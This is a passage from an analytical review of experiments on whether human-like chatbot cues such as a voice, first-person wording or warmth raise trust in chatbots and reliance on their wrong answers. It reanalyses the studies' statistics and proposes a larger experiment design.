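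Expressions of doubt are harder to replace. A complete ban on "I" would rule out "I'm not sure, but...", which seems to help people reject wrong answers. An impersonal warning that clearly attributes the doubt to the system, such as "This answer may be wrong", might work just as well, but "It's not clear, but..." is too ambiguous to show whether it would.

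## Whether seeming human leads people to rely on wrong answers

The worry about human-like cues is that a cue such as a voice makes a chatbot seem more human, which leads people to trust it more and so act on more of its answers, including the wrong ones. Any of these steps can fail, and a weak effect at an early step limits the effects that follow.

Cohn and colleagues tested only the start of this chain. The voice made their pseudo-LLM seem slightly more human, but using the word "I" did not. Because nearly all the answers were right and participants didn't have to act on them, the experiment could not show whether the voice leads people into errors. A voice that makes right answers more convincing might do the same for wrong ones, but people might notice the errors anyway.

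Few studies of trust in AI measure what people do. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) covers 33 studies of how design affects trust, published between 2023 and mid-2025. Twenty-four relied entirely on what people said about their trust, and only seven recorded any behaviour. The review's search terms included "trust questionnaire" and "trust scale", which may have biased the sample towards self-reports.

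### From human-likeness to trust

In the Google experiment, people who gave the system a higher human-likeness score also found it more trustworthy. Each extra point out of 25 was associated with about 30% higher odds of a better trustworthiness rating (a rise of 0.26 in log-odds). A difference of one standard deviation (about 4.35 points) was associated with about three times the odds.

The association is strong, but it does not show that seeming human causes trust. Participants gave both ratings at the end of the same session, so anyone who liked the system could have rated it higher on both. The two measures also overlap, because one of the five human-likeness items was about competence, and the definition of trust that Cohn and colleagues quote includes the belief that another will behave competently.

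The voice is a better test because the researchers assigned it at random. It raised the human-likeness score by 0.72 points. If the association were entirely causal, trustworthiness should have risen by about 0.72 × 0.26 = 0.19 in log-odds. The researchers found no significant rise, but this is only weak evidence against a causal link, because a rough calculation suggests that an experiment of this size had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a rise that small.

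Age differences fit the idea that people trust a system and believe its answers more when it seems human, but they do not confirm it. In the 2026 re-analysis, Cohn and colleagues found that the youngest group, aged 18 to 26, saw the system as less human-like, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. The same pattern would appear if this group gave lower ratings in general. The voice raised ratings of human-likeness and accuracy by similar amounts in every age group, so its effect did not depend on how human a group found the system to begin with. In earlier research, younger people trusted voice assistants more than older people did but trusted self-driving cars less.

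*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested the link with many cues at once. In its second study, 2,400 people in six countries chatted in writing with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally and varied its reply speed. It also expressed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

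People rated the first version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale. They then played a game for real money, in which each person chose how many of 100 points to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. The average amount sent differed by only 0.002 standard deviations between the two versions. With about 600 people per version, the margin of error rules out a rise of more than about 0.12 standard deviations. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly overall either.

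Participants knew that the chatbot aimed to maximise its own points, so the game measured whether they trusted it to share, not whether they believed its statements. Someone who saw it as more human might even have expected it to be greedier. Conversations about favourite foods also contain few facts that a chatbot could get wrong, and a voice might have had a different effect from text.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the human-like versions did not seem more competent or intelligent. The Google results partly fit this idea, because the voice raised perceived accuracy and may also have made the system seem more competent. A direct test would have to vary competence and human-likeness separately, which neither experiment did.

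The averages may also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design raised self-reported trust. In Japan, trust fell when the chatbot had the human-like name and style without the added warmth. These comparisons involved only about 100 people per version. The researchers made 108 such comparisons, across six countries, six outcomes and three versions, so about five would look significant by chance. These results are a good reason to repeat the Google experiment outside the United States, but they do not establish that a human-like chatbot would be trusted less in Japan.

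An earlier study by the same team gives a reason to doubt human-likeness scores. Of 1,100 people in ten countries, 75% rated a chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire asked. But when they described in their own words what made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%) or how fast the replies came (22%). The Google questionnaire also asked how conscious the system seemed, and some participants may not have considered this until they read the question.

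### From trust to reliance

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closer to testing whether seeming human leads people to rely on wrong answers, although they varied a chatbot's warmth rather than its voice. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer to each, three of them right and three wrong. For example, one question asked which animals other than primates were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong one was Asian elephants.

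Some participants saw the answers in a neutral style, while others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could ask the chatbot follow-up questions or search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

| Chatbot's answer | Agreement with the neutral chatbot | Agreement with the warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73% | 84% |
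| Wrong | 34% | 51% |

These percentages are for a typical participant and question, calculated from the published coefficients. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement (an increase of 0.72 in log-odds). If warmth made no difference, a result at least this large would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads people to rely on wrong answers.

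However, warmth raised agreement with right answers by almost as much (0.66, p = 0.057). Only the result for wrong answers falls just under the usual limit of 0.05, but the difference between the two effects is far smaller than the margin of error. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to agree in general, rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even this general effect is uncertain. When the researchers analysed all the answers together, which should have given a more precise estimate, the effect fell to 0.47 and was not significant (p = 0.077).

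Warmth did not significantly change how many questions people got right. Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

The results for trust were clearer. People whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, and they were less likely to consult other sources. They also agreed more often with right answers, so trust made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. These results support the link from trust to reliance, but they are again correlations. Participants also reported their trust after the task, so using the chatbot could have changed it.

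Checking was largely habitual. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. Warmth had no significant effect on checking. If most people either always check or never do, a voice is also unlikely to have much effect on how often they check, which fits the Google result on intention to check.

### When an assistant is always wrong

People might learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps making mistakes, however human it seems. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser.

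In the first three experiments, the researchers told an LLM adviser to argue for a particular answer. For some participants, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows the share of participants who then switched to its answer, grouped by whether they had learned the correct answer after each conversation.

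| Fifth question | Feedback | LLM previously always right | LLM previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant was confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, participants did not rely less on an LLM that had given four wrong answers (the difference between 38% and 48% is not significant). With feedback, they relied much less on the LLM that had been wrong, but many still followed it when they were unsure of their own answer. In a final survey, they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, although 61% had adopted its last answer. They had already received feedback on that answer, so the rating does not show how much they trusted the LLM when they followed it. These participants had little to lose by switching, because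 the researchers did not pay them for correct answers. The researchers also estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

Listeners' confidence gave them some protection against false answers. Across the experiments, when listeners were 90% sure of the opposite view, an LLM arguing for a false answer did about 17 percentage points worse than one arguing for a true answer. When they were only 50% sure, the difference was about one point. People usually ask chatbots about things they do not know, such as the usual dose of an antibiotic in the Google experiment, so they will often lack this protection.

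The fourth experiment compared LLMs with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone received feedback, and the advisers had been right either every time or half the time. People ended up choosing the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. This does not mean that they preferred machines as such, because the human advisers often had to defend answers they did not understand, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the LLMs'.

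The comparison shows that an adviser can be very persuasive without passing for a person. Of the participants who talked to the LLM, 94% correctly judged that it was an AI. Of those who talked to a person, 53% thought their adviser was an AI. If seeming human increased reliance, the people who believed they were talking to a person should have been easier to persuade. The persuasion rates in the two groups were 51% and 47%, not a significant difference. But with only 123 people, the margin of error is about 18 points.

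What the adviser wrote seems to have mattered more. In the third experiment, an LLM that could argue its case persuaded 42% of people, while a one-line message stating the answer persuaded 17%. Google's pseudo-LLM, which gave a short answer and never defended it, was closer to the one-line message. When an LLM's first message included flattery, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. But the warm chatbot in the study by Yazan and colleagues praised every question, and that praise could explain the chatbot's effect even if people did not see the chatbot as more human.

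Trust in LLMs also started high. In the fourth experiment, when the LLM disagreed with a participant in the first conversation, it persuaded the participant 83% of the time. That leaves limited room for a voice to increase reliance, at least when the LLM can argue. It also suggests that removing human-like cues would do little to protect people from wrong answers.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested whether the Google cues lead people to rely on wrong answers. Anderl and colleagues included errors in their spoken texts, but they measured how credible the texts seemed to people, not whether people relied on them.

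A better test could keep the four versions of the Google system but make half its answers wrong, chosen at random for each participant. Participants would answer each question alone, see or hear the chatbot's answer, then give a final answer and be paid if it was correct. The first answer is important because someone who already believed what the chatbot said is not relying on it.

More agreement would not be enough to show harm. If a voice raised agreement only with right answers, it would reduce underreliance. If it raised agreement only with wrong answers, it would increase overreliance. If it raised both, the effect would depend on how often the chatbot was right. For questions with two options:

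Change in correct decisions = p × R − (1 − p) × W

Here p is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, R is the rise in agreement with right answers, and W is the rise in agreement with wrong ones. Suppose a voice raised R by 4 percentage points and W by 8. If the chatbot was right half the time, the share of correct decisions would fall by 2 points. If it was right 90% of the time, the share would rise by 2.8 points. The formula treats all decisions as equally important, so it would need different weights for decisions about medication, where one wrong answer could do more harm than several right ones do good.

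The clearest sign of miscalibration would be a smaller gap between agreement with right and wrong answers, because people's reliance would then depend less on whether the chatbot was correct. The researchers should compare the two rates in log-odds as well as percentages. When people already accept most right answers, that rate has little room to rise, so the percentage gap can shrink even if a cue raises the log-odds of accepting every answer by the same amount. In the study of warmth, two nearly equal effects in log-odds corresponded to rises of 11 and 17 percentage points.

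The experiment should also measure how human the system seems to participants. If the voice increased reliance on wrong answers without making the system seem more human, something else would be the cause, perhaps hearing and reading the same answer at once. Giving half the participants feedback would show whether they learn to correct for the voice's influence.

Such an experiment would need to be large. A rough calculation, using the variation between people that Yazan and colleagues estimated, suggests that with a sample the size of Google's and ten wrong answers per person, the experiment could reliably detect a voice effect of 3 or 4 percentage points on agreement with those answers. With 199 people and three wrong answers each, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 14 points.
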